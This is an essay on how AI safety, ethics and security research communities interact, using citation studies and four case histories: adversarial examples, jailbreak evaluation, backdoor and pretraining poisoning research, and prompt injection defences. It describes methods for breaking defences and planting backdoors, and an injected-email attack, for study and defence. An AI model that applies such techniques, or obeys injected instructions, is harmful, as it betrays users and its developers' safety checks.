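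So research on attacks seems to have formed a fairly coherent literature, separate from the best-known statement of AI safety. This may be the closest anyone has come to measuring the gap between safety and security through citations, but it is a weak measure. Each paper belongs to a single cluster, so a paper on adversarial examples could cite *Concrete Problems* and still be placed in a different cluster. Toner and Acharya don't report how many citations ran between the clusters, or how many of the papers came from security conferences. ETO's data include counts of how often each cluster cites the others, so someone with access could find the first number without much work.

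The brief can't be used to assess research on AI ethics, because none of its search terms was about fairness or bias. Its eight clusters are also out of date. The Map had a major update in August 2021, before the brief came out, and ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* describes a more fundamental change. Some of the old clusters contained articles on unrelated subjects because one cited another, so since December 2025 ETO has grouped articles by both citations and similar wording in their titles and abstracts. The nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond to the old ones.

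This probably makes the Map better for finding research on a subject, but it is worse for finding separations between research communities. Two groups that describe a problem in similar words can now share a cluster even if neither has ever cited the other, so the Map can hide their separation.

Recent safety research also had little influence on the boundaries of the new clusters. According to ETO, only articles more than 1,000 days old could affect the boundaries, and it then added newer articles to the clusters they were most connected to. The last full update was in the summer of 2025. If the 1,000 days count back from then, nothing published after about autumn 2022 affected the boundaries. That would exclude nearly everything written since the release of ChatGPT, including most of the language model research that makes up much of the safety work in Silva and Oduro's corpus.

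### What ETO counts as safety

ETO also counts safety research directly. Its staff labelled some articles by hand, then used the labels to develop software that classifies the rest. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% but still made up only about 2% of all AI research. Toner and Acharya had put the share below 1%, using a narrower selection. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

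Newer figures, for 2019–2024, come from the *AI safety* page in ETO's Research Almanac. It lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. China has 6,772, or 12%, although it leads in ETO's figures for adversarial machine learning. Safety output is growing faster in China (365%) than in the United States (66%), and fastest in India (1,481%), where output started very low.

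The American share was 30% in the 2018–2023 data, but the drop since then probably isn't a real collapse. Thirty percent of 45,000 articles is 13,500, which is more American articles than are in the new edition, though it covers a later and busier period. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which may explain much of the difference.

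These totals are hard to use as evidence about communities because of what they count. ETO defines safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their job in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes alignment, adversarial examples, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes arguments about what fairness means, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and studies of AI research itself. An audit that found bias in a face recognition program would therefore count as safety research, but a philosopher's paper on whether the program was fair would not. Research agendas do not ordinarily count either, so *Concrete Problems* might well be excluded.

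ETO counts a wide range of work as AI safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* picked out clusters in 2024 whose themes included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial machine learning could make up a large part of the total. ETO's count for that subject implies about 33,000 articles over the same six years, which would be nearly 60% of the 56,000 safety articles if they all counted as safety. The true overlap is surely smaller, because different classifiers produced the two counts and some research on attacks would not meet the safety definition.

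Related labels are no better defined. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes 18 clusters of research on "trustworthy AI" with 29,858 articles, almost the same number as the Almanac then gave for AI safety. The two subjects overlap but are not the same.

ETO's *Hot topics in cybersecurity research*, which used the older clusters based on citations alone, found 14 cybersecurity clusters that were large and fast-growing. Six of them, including the top three, overlapped with AI. Some of this work uses AI to detect intruders or spam, and some protects AI systems themselves, for example against attempts to find out whose records were in the training data. ETO does not mention alignment, but the search kept only clusters with at least 400 articles from the previous five years, so it would have missed a small literature that joined security to alignment.

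### Scoring how papers treat the other field

In the October 2026 version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University went beyond citations and measured how directly AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss the other field. They used a language model to judge the full text of 3,555 papers, about half from each field.

The ethics half consists of the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018, about 1,770 papers. Safety had no conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with 383 papers from an earlier review of theirs and added about 1,400 from the 35 labs and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts and papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids.

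The model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields. A paper gets 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it cites it in passing, and 4 if the relationship between the fields is its central topic. Sharing a subject with the other field doesn't raise the score, so an ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback still gets 1 unless it discusses what safety researchers think.

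The integration score measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. The engagement and integration scores together define four modes. Disengaged papers score low on both. Papers in the confrontation mode, such as polemics against the other field, score high on engagement and low on integration. Papers in the compartmentalized coexistence mode draw on both sets of concerns but do not discuss the tensions between the fields. Papers in the critical bridging mode, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, score high on both.

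They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. The other 163 divide as follows:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The model also recorded whether each paper referred to the other field or its literature at all. It found no such reference in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. About a third of all papers do refer to the other field, but only about one in seven of those falls outside the disengaged group. The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged therefore include several hundred that mention the other field, so that figure slightly overstates the separation.

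### What "disengaged" means

The scores can't show that disengagement is a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, as an earlier version of the paper describes it. Someone who proves a theorem about exploration in reinforcement learning has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics, but would still be scored as disengaged.

It is also unclear what percentage would be normal. Most research papers are about a problem, not the relationship between two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no comparison, such as how often ethics papers discuss human–computer interaction as a field, or how often safety papers discuss robotics. If those figures were also around 5%, the figure for safety and ethics would not be unusual. The share of papers that never refer to the other field is easier to interpret, though a comparison would help there too.

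The sampling adds to the problem, because they chose ethics papers by venue and safety papers largely by laboratory, and big laboratories do many things besides safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to exclude papers that were not about safety, but their safety examples include *Consistency Models*, a paper on generating images quickly, which they list under malicious deepfakes. The most common safety risk in their data, with 282 papers, is "suboptimal modeling choices", which would also describe much ordinary machine learning. Papers like these seldom discuss AI ethics, but many probably don't discuss AI safety as a field either.

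The venue rule causes a different kind of error. A safety researcher's paper at AIES counts as ethics, and a paper by an ethicist at a company laboratory can count as safety. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, a 2021 report by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, probably entered the corpus as a safety paper. Some of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields may therefore be by people who would call themselves ethics researchers. Labels based on a paper's subject, like Silva and Oduro's, would give a cleaner comparison.

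### Ethics papers confront safety more often

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are from ethics and six from safety. They make up 37% of the ethics papers outside the disengaged group, compared with 7% of the safety papers. Such an uneven split would rarely occur by chance, but with only six confrontational safety papers, a few wrong labels would change the ratio a lot.

This doesn't mean that ethics researchers are more hostile. They publish criticism of other people's ideas at FAccT and AIES, where it is a recognised kind of scholarship. Safety researchers do much of their arguing on web forums, which the corpus leaves out, so the table would miss any forum post that dismissed AI ethics.

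"Confrontation" also covers more than abuse. The model's instructions assigned low integration to any paper that adopted the other field's concerns but rejected its approach, so a careful critique could be grouped with a polemic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote H. R. Schopmans's 2022 study of how experts talk about AI among the papers with high engagement. Schopmans observes that experts who stand to gain from government support for AI are particularly likely to call its spread inevitable. This kind of argument is about interests and evidence, and a safety researcher could learn from it.

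The two fields disagree less about particular dangers than the word "confrontational" suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record each of the 163 papers' positions on specific risks and remedies. Of 1,254 recorded positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions and only 1.4%, about 17 cases, rejected it. Even if all 17 came from confrontational papers, that would be about one rejection for every two such papers. Most of the dispute may therefore be about emphasis and framing. However, nobody checked the model's coding against an independent reading.

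Catastrophic risk is the clearest example. About 44% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers discuss how to anticipate catastrophe and whether others have framed it badly, compared with 21% of coexisting papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 15 such themes, and for 14 of them the differences between modes were not statistically significant. They conclude that papers in all three modes draw on a common set of themes, but the groups are too small for a lack of significant differences to show that. Catastrophe is one of the 14 themes, despite the gap between 44% and 21%.

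### How reliable were the model's scores?

To check the model, reviewers scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the reviewers read the model's reasons.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the higher figures as the result of independent human verification, but only the lower ones are independent. The reviewer's revised scores may still be more accurate, because the model had to quote passages to support its scores, and these could point the reviewer to a relevant paragraph they had missed in a long paper. The reviewer may also have changed some scores because the model's explanation sounded convincing. A third person could have shown which happened more often by scoring the disputed papers without seeing either answer.

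In the table above, integration separates confrontation from bridging. Agreement on integration was weaker, with a kappa of 0.38, so a good many papers could be in the wrong row.

The 95.4% figure is less sensitive to such mistakes, but it depends on how many engaged papers the model missed. The reviewers checked only 100 of about 3,390 disengaged papers. Even if they had found no mistakes, the error rate could have been as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), or about 100 missed papers. That is more than any of the three smaller groups contains. The disengaged share would still be above 92%, so the main finding would hold, but the smaller groups' counts of 72, 59 and 32 are much less certain than they look.

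### Adversarial robustness is missing from the bridges

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by subject. Adversarial robustness is a subject of 20.19% of disengaged papers, or about 685, but of none of the 59 bridging papers. If bridging papers covered it at the same rate, about 12 would do so, and the probability of finding none by chance would be around two in a million.

The pattern extends beyond robustness. Papers outside the disengaged group tend to address questions about values and governance rather than technical ones. Discrimination appears as a risk in 42–50% of them, depending on the mode, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18–25% work on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. Papers that engage with the other field also mention opaque automated decisions as a danger more often, but work on explaining them less often.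 None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so their consistent direction is more persuasive than any single figure.

Part of the zero for robustness comes from the scoring rules. Under the instructions, a paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness technique is merely mixing topics unless it treats them as the concerns of two fields and connects them. Showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination "is not enough by itself". So a paper showing that a defence against adversarial examples made a face recognition program less accurate for Black women might not count as bridging, even though both communities would want to know about it. One author also assigned each paper up to three subjects from its title and abstract alone, so a long policy paper with a section on robustness could easily have received three other labels.

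Some technical work spans both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one example, a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning in a way that is both robust and private is harder for a program than achieving either property alone. The proof seems to be grouped with the coexisting papers, as expected for mathematics that doesn't require discussing how the two fields relate.

Still, given the zero, researchers who try to connect safety with ethics apparently don't address robustness to attack, one of the main subjects that safety shares with security. In the safety part of the classification, the most common kinds of attack are small changes to inputs (130 papers), jailbreaking (82), prompts designed to cause failure (60) and data poisoning (33).

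The study can't measure the gap between AI safety and AI security because it sorts papers into only two fields, safety and ethics. A paper that used methods from computer security would count as one or the other. The design could easily be adapted by scoring papers from USENIX Security and ACM CCS on whether they discuss AI safety, and safety papers on whether they discuss security, with independent human scores from the start.

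### Shared subjects, different questions

Ethics and safety papers can overlap in subject even when they don't mention the other field. For an earlier part of the project, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies separately for ethics and safety, then labelled every paper using both lists. Disengaged ethics papers took 17% of their labels from the safety list, and disengaged safety papers took 28% of theirs from the ethics list. Among the other papers, the shares were 30–39% for ethics and 56–61% for safety.

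These percentages are probably too high, because the lists contain near-duplicates. For example, "unreliability of AI benchmarks" is listed as an ethics risk and "benchmark inflation" as a safety risk. Jailbreaking is on both lists. A safety paper about a bad benchmark could appear to cross into ethics because the annotator chose one phrase over the other.

The content of the papers shows the overlap more clearly. Ethics and safety researchers both worry about models that nobody can explain. Ethics researchers often ask whether a person who was refused a loan can understand the decision and do something about it, while safety researchers try to work out what happens inside the model so that they can monitor and control it. Both groups also care where training data came from. Ethics researchers often focus on copyright, abusive content or accountability, and safety researchers more often on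 what a model has memorised and how well it handles new cases. Work under the same label can therefore address two different questions, and an answer to one may not help much with the other.

### Are the abstracts becoming more alike?

Software can also compare texts without any list of subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program called SentenceBERT, which turns a title and abstract into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows:

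cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A simpler version counts just two words. Suppose one abstract contains "fairness" three times and "reward" once, and another contains "fairness" once and "reward" three times. Their arrows are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 3 + 3 = 6. Each arrow has a length of √10, so dividing 6 by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6. An abstract twice as long as the first, with counts of (6, 2), would have a similarity of 1 to the first, because only the direction matters. The calculation is the same for SentenceBERT's numbers, although they are not word counts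 and most have no simple meaning.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety and ethics abstracts from the same year and found that their average similarity rose over time. They also compared each year's abstracts with the average of the other field's whole corpus. Safety abstracts moved towards the ethics average, but ethics abstracts did not move towards the safety average in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that safety may be becoming more like ethics.

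They caution that some of the recent convergence may be in style, because many researchers now write with AI tools, which tend to make scientific prose more uniform. There are two fairly easy ways to test this. The first is to look for a rise in similarity before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which chatbots could hardly have caused. The second is to check whether safety abstracts have also grown more similar to abstracts in an unrelated field, such as chemistry. If they have, the common cause is probably the writing tools.

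The apparent movement of safety towards ethics could also come from the dates of the papers. The ethics corpus starts in 2018, but the safety corpus includes earlier work, so the safety average partly reflects older research and vocabulary that a recent ethics abstract is unlikely to resemble. A recent safety abstract, however, is compared with an average of fairly recent ethics papers. Comparing each abstract with the other field's average for the same year would remove this problem.

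Even if the wording has really converged, the communities may not be in closer contact. Safety researchers used to write a lot about robots and game-playing programs, but many now study the same chatbots as ethics researchers. That would make their abstracts more alike even if neither group read the other's papers. In the October 2026 version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh moved the similarity chart to an appendix and wrote that their charts of this kind were too high-level to support detailed analysis. That seems right. Despite its faults, the model's finding that most papers never refer to the other field is better evidence of whether the two communities read each other.

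## Four problems that crossed community borders

The history of a single problem can show whether one community used another's work. Deep learning researchers rediscovered adversarial examples without citing the security researchers who already knew about evasion. Work on backdoors and prompt injection moved more easily between security and safety. Ethics researchers still do most of the research on safeguards that work badly for speakers of African American English, although the safeguards are a safety measure.

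### Adversarial examples, found twice

Security researchers had been studying how spammers evade filters since 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came to the subject in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) while trying to find out what image-recognition networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's answer. According to *Wild Patterns*, they expected to have to alter the background or the shape of an object, but changes that people could hardly see were enough.

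The paper cites 13 works, none of them security research. The closest parallel it draws is with hard-negative mining, which improves a vision system by training it on pictures it gets wrong.

Much of what Szegedy's group found overlapped with work Biggio's group published the same year. Both groups used a model's gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to an input alter the output fastest. Both also found that an attack built for one model often worked on another. In one experiment, Szegedy's group trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits and made altered digits that fooled the first. When they enlarged the alterations somewhat, the second network got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

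Independent discovery has some value as confirmation, and this paper made the subject famous. But deep learning researchers then spent several years rediscovering other things security researchers had already worked out, such as how to practise an attack on a substitute model. They also kept looking for the smallest change to an input that would fool a model, which was useful for studying what a network had learned but less useful for testing its security. A spammer, for example, can make large changes to a message as long as people can still read it. *Wild Patterns* therefore recommends gradually strengthening the attack and plotting how fast the model's accuracy falls.

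The most useful lesson that deep learning researchers missed was that a defence can withstand one attack and still be vulnerable to another that suits it better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinear model made it robust. But their attack was better suited to linear detectors. Šrndić and Laskov then wrote *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* with Biggio's group, and later used that paper's attack on nonlinear models to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

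### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Šrndić and Laskov's first test lacked what is now called adaptive evaluation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. The idea is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public.

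Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give a definition of robustness that explains why weak tests mislead. In slightly simplified notation, the worst an attacker can do to a model f on an input x is

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

where C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and d measures how different two outputs are. For most realistic models, nobody can calculate this maximum exactly. An attack gives a lower bound, because it shows that the model can go at least this far wrong. A mathematical proof can give an upper bound. A weak attack therefore produces a low number, which is easy to mistake for a robust model.

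Athalye and colleagues also recommend choosing the best attack for each picture. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who uses whichever one works on each picture leaves it with 0%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless as a guide for the attacker. Some did this with abrupt, stepwise operations, some with randomness, and some with calculations so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Pictures that could fool the model still existed, but the usual method of finding them no longer worked.

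Athalye and colleagues got around these obstacles by replacing the stepwise operations with smooth approximations, averaging over the randomness and rewriting the long calculations. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. These are four of the results:

| What the defence did | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded pixel values in steps and trained on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% |
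| Compressed pictures or rebuilt them from clean pieces | over 60% | 0% |
| Moved pictures towards ones a generative model found likely | 46% | 9% |
| Resized and padded pictures at random | 32.8% | 0% |

The researchers who proposed the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind by optimising over many random versions at once.

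The stepwise encoding lowered accuracy under attack. A network trained on attacked pictures in the ordinary way kept about 50% accuracy against the same attack, compared with 30% for one that also used the encoding. The encoding's designers had trained their network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a strong one.

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both trained networks on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not show that either was less robust than its designers claimed. The study excluded two defences backed by mathematical proofs, so the seven-in-nine failure rate applies only to defences that relied on experiments.

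The paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, although one of its authors, David Wagner, was an established computer security researcher. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) then turned such lessons into general advice. Its nine authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2013 deep learning paper, so security and deep learning researchers were clearly working together by then.

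The advice was hard to follow well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on 13 more defences. Almost all of the papers proposing them had included some adaptive testing, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, so the test was not adaptive in any useful sense.

### From pictures to jailbreaks

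Many language-model defences repeated the mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 of them, most with success rates above 90%. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Jailbreaks are also harder to study than altered pictures. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that another decade of work could produce little progress, because the problem no longer has clear limits. In image research, the attacker could change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, and success meant a wrong label. Attackers of language models can usually write anything, and they succeed when they get a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, so a defence that filters outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly simply because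 the filter and the judge make the same mistakes.

Weak tests are also harder to spot for chatbots than for image classifiers. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always fool a classifier, if only by replacing the picture with a different one, so an attack that fails under these conditions must be faulty. This check doesn't carry over easily to chatbots. Schwinn and colleagues report that even unlimited attacks often failed without a lot of human effort, and that people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

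Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even if nobody can measure it precisely, but they want scientific work to focus on smaller, well-defined problems. That seems sensible for measuring progress, although the problem of small changes to images was well defined and was still largely unsolved after ten years.

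Some newer work has at least made adaptive testing an explicit rule. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests combinations of jailbreak defences against attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence that required too many resources to test this way.

The communities duplicated work early on, then knowledge passed successfully between them around 2018. The later failures are harder to blame on their separation. People building defences for language models could find the warnings at machine learning conferences, and some of the researchers who had given those warnings were still repeating them. Nicholas Carlini, for example, worked on the 2018 and 2019 papers and, after moving from Berkeley to Google Brain and then Anthropic, on *Position*. A simpler explanation is that adaptive testing takes skilled work for every new defence, and a weaker test usually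 makes the defence look better.

### Backdoors, from the supply chain to safety training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as a supply-chain problem. Because training a neural network was expensive, many people paid a cloud company to do it or adapted a finished model they had downloaded. A dishonest supplier could provide a network that passed all the customer's tests but still contained a backdoor.

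They demonstrated this with a network that recognised American road signs. It mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. After they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present, so the backdoor had partly survived.

Gu and colleagues cited earlier security work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, including the 2011 survey by Ling Huang and colleagues. They also distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples, which exploit flaws in an honestly trained model. Better defences against adversarial examples would not necessarily stop backdoors, because a backdoor relies on a network's normal ability to recognise a feature of the input and respond to it.

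Safety researchers have a different reason to study backdoors. They worry that a model could behave well while its developers test it and badly once people rely on it, perhaps without any attacker. To study this, they can deliberately give a model a backdoor, apply the training that is supposed to make it safe, and check whether the trigger still works. The earlier experiment with Swedish road signs was similar, although its retraining was meant to teach the network new signs, not to remove bad behaviour.

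The question is harder for language models because they go through several stages of training. Rando and colleagues point out that later stages can overwrite earlier poisoning. Attackers may also want behaviour that safety training explicitly targets, such as producing harmful content, so whether it survives depends on that training as well as the poisoning. Testing this properly means training models from scratch, with and without the poison, and a single run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

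In 2025, a collaboration with more resources took up part of the problem. It included Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute until that year. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe their experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* as the largest on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Their models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

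About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage, an attack that took 250 documents in the smallest dataset would have taken about 10,800 in the largest. Instead, the number stayed nearly constant, so the poisoned share shrank to a tiny fraction as the datasets grew. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

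As research on poisoning spread between communities, the assumption that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data seems to have spread with it. Gu and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that poisoning research typically made this assumption. It was reasonable for a small spam filter, but it is misleading when the training data is a large part of the internet, because an attacker may easily publish 250 documents but be unable to control 1% of the data.

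The study's largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the backdoors it tested in pretraining produced simple behaviour, such as gibberish. It also mainly addressed how much poisoned data an attacker needs, rather than whether safety training can remove every kind of hidden behaviour. But the transfer between fields was successful in most respects, because a problem from computer security reached people with the computing power to test it at a larger scale, and they corrected a long-standing assumption.

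### Prompt injection and the separation of instructions from data

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger. In this attack, known as prompt injection, the model receives the user's request and the email as a single sequence of text. It may follow the stranger's instruction because nothing reliably marks one part as a command and the other as material to read.

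Web developers had dealt with a similar problem for decades. Early websites often built database commands by inserting text that visitors had typed into forms. In an attack known as SQL injection, a visitor types text that the database treats as part of the command. The standard solution is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

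In 2022, soon after Riley Goodside publicised examples of prompt injection, the programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an attack already known in computer security. The problem therefore came from practitioners rather than from a safety or security conference.

The names can still cause confusion. Lin and colleagues use "prompt injection" for tricking a chatbot past its safety filters, which Rando and colleagues would call a jailbreak. In a typical prompt injection, a third party attacks the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The distinction matters because some of the best defences against prompt injection do very little against jailbreaks.

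The database solution doesn't transfer directly, because a language model has no separate channel for instructions that it is guaranteed to respect. Researchers have therefore often tried to help models distinguish instructions from data. They mark the untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it, train the model to ignore commands inside it, or use a detector to flag suspicious passages.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares seven such defences on small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attacks rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked especially strong let through as many as half of the adaptive attacks. These tests used 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable,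 because testing every case would have taken too many resources. If the fixed-attack figures came from a broader set of cases, the selection could explain part of the increase.

Google's developers had also learned from the research on images. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites the 2019 advice and the 2020 study of 13 failed defences as reasons to use adaptive tests. Google was thus applying the lesson to AI assistants within about five years, while many academic evaluations still used fixed attacks.

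Another kind of defence limits the damage when the model is fooled, using two ideas from computer security. Access control restricts which actions a program can take, whatever it attempts. Information-flow tracking labels data by its source and keeps the label attached as the data moves through a system, so that untrusted data cannot influence a sensitive action unnoticed.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted emails or web pages but has no access to tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against a policy before acting. For example, it might refuse to send a private document to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

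*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) goes further with a non-interference guarantee. In computer security, non-interference means that untrusted inputs cannot affect a protected part of the system. Here the protected part is the choice and approval of actions. In adaptive tests, no attacker could authorise an action or change which operation the system carried out, even with full knowledge of the defence.

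The guarantee doesn't cover everything the model writes. An injected instruction could still distort a summary, for instance, so the designers had to test by experiment how well their defence stopped injected instructions. It stopped 94% of them in a fixed set of tests. Someone's bank account is protected by the guarantee, so it doesn't depend on that 94% rate, which would be too low to keep it safe.

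This approach suits prompt injection because the worst damage usually comes from an action, such as sending a file, which software outside the model can block. With a jailbreak, the text itself is often the harm, and a permission check can't catch it without some way to judge what the text means. Access control can also stop an assistant from doing its job. If a user asks it to do whatever their manager's email says, the email has to be able to influence what the assistant does, and a strict policy may prevent that.

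Of the four problems, prompt injection is the clearest example of a successful transfer between communities. The people who named it recognised the connection with computer security, and later researchers used that field's methods as well as its vocabulary. Researchers still took several years to get from the comparison with databases to systems that enforced a similar separation, and much of their work in between focused on solving the problem inside the model.

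### Safeguards that fail some users

In the years before ChatGPT, language models often produced insults and slurs they had picked up from the internet. Researchers developed several ways to "detoxify" the models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that these methods made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minorities.

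The researchers applied four methods to GPT-2, an early language model, to reduce toxic output. One method trained the model further on non-toxic text. Two others steered its word choice as it generated text, one using a toxicity classifier and the other using a smaller language model. The last generated ten answers and kept the least toxic.

The first experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The classifier method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in what Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

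For African American English, they used tweets paired with White-Aligned English versions of the same content. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on the White-Aligned versions. As they strengthened the method that used a smaller model, the ratio rose to almost 400. At that method's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite. The ratio of almost 400 probably exaggerates what a user would notice, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives even a few words an extremely low probability.

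The second experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety of English and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually also made the writing worse, especially for African American English. The models tended to change the subject. With the smaller-model method, crowdworkers judged the detoxified continuation to be more on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English.

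Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the examples of toxic and non-toxic text that all four methods relied on. The people who label such examples are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse also mentions minorities, so words such as "gay" become associated with toxicity. The methods then suppress the dialect and these words along with the insults. The same unfamiliarity could have affected the crowdworkers in the second experiment, although comparing two continuations of the same prompt should have reduced the effect.

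Researchers had documented both biases before most of these detoxification methods came out, so the developers could have checked for them from the beginning. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Lucas Dixon and others, presented at the ethics conference AIES, and a 2019 paper by Maarten Sap, who also co-wrote the 2021 study.

The abstract of the 2021 paper treats safety and equity as separate goals, with detoxification serving the first and harming the second. But it also describes the failure in terms that safety researchers use, reporting that detoxified models became more fragile when text differed from their training data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called this problem robustness to distributional shift. A safeguard that stops working properly when people speak differently could easily count as a safety failure.

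Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported a related problem in *Nature* in 2024. Language models made more negative judgements about speakers of African American English, for example by matching them with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots safer and more helpful, did not remove this prejudice and could widen the gap between the polite things models said openly about Black people and the stereotypes they applied to the dialect. The ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus also include several from 2020 to 2022 on toxicity classifiers and one from 2025 on alignment training that found harm to racialised users.

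Only one category of safety research in that corpus, testing for harm and trustworthiness, explicitly includes biased outputs, and none of the 91 papers in that category makes race a substantial topic. Safety researchers may have read the ethics papers anyway, and AI companies may run tests they don't publish. But in the published record this is a case of neglect, because safety research has hardly taken up evidence that its own safeguards fail some users.

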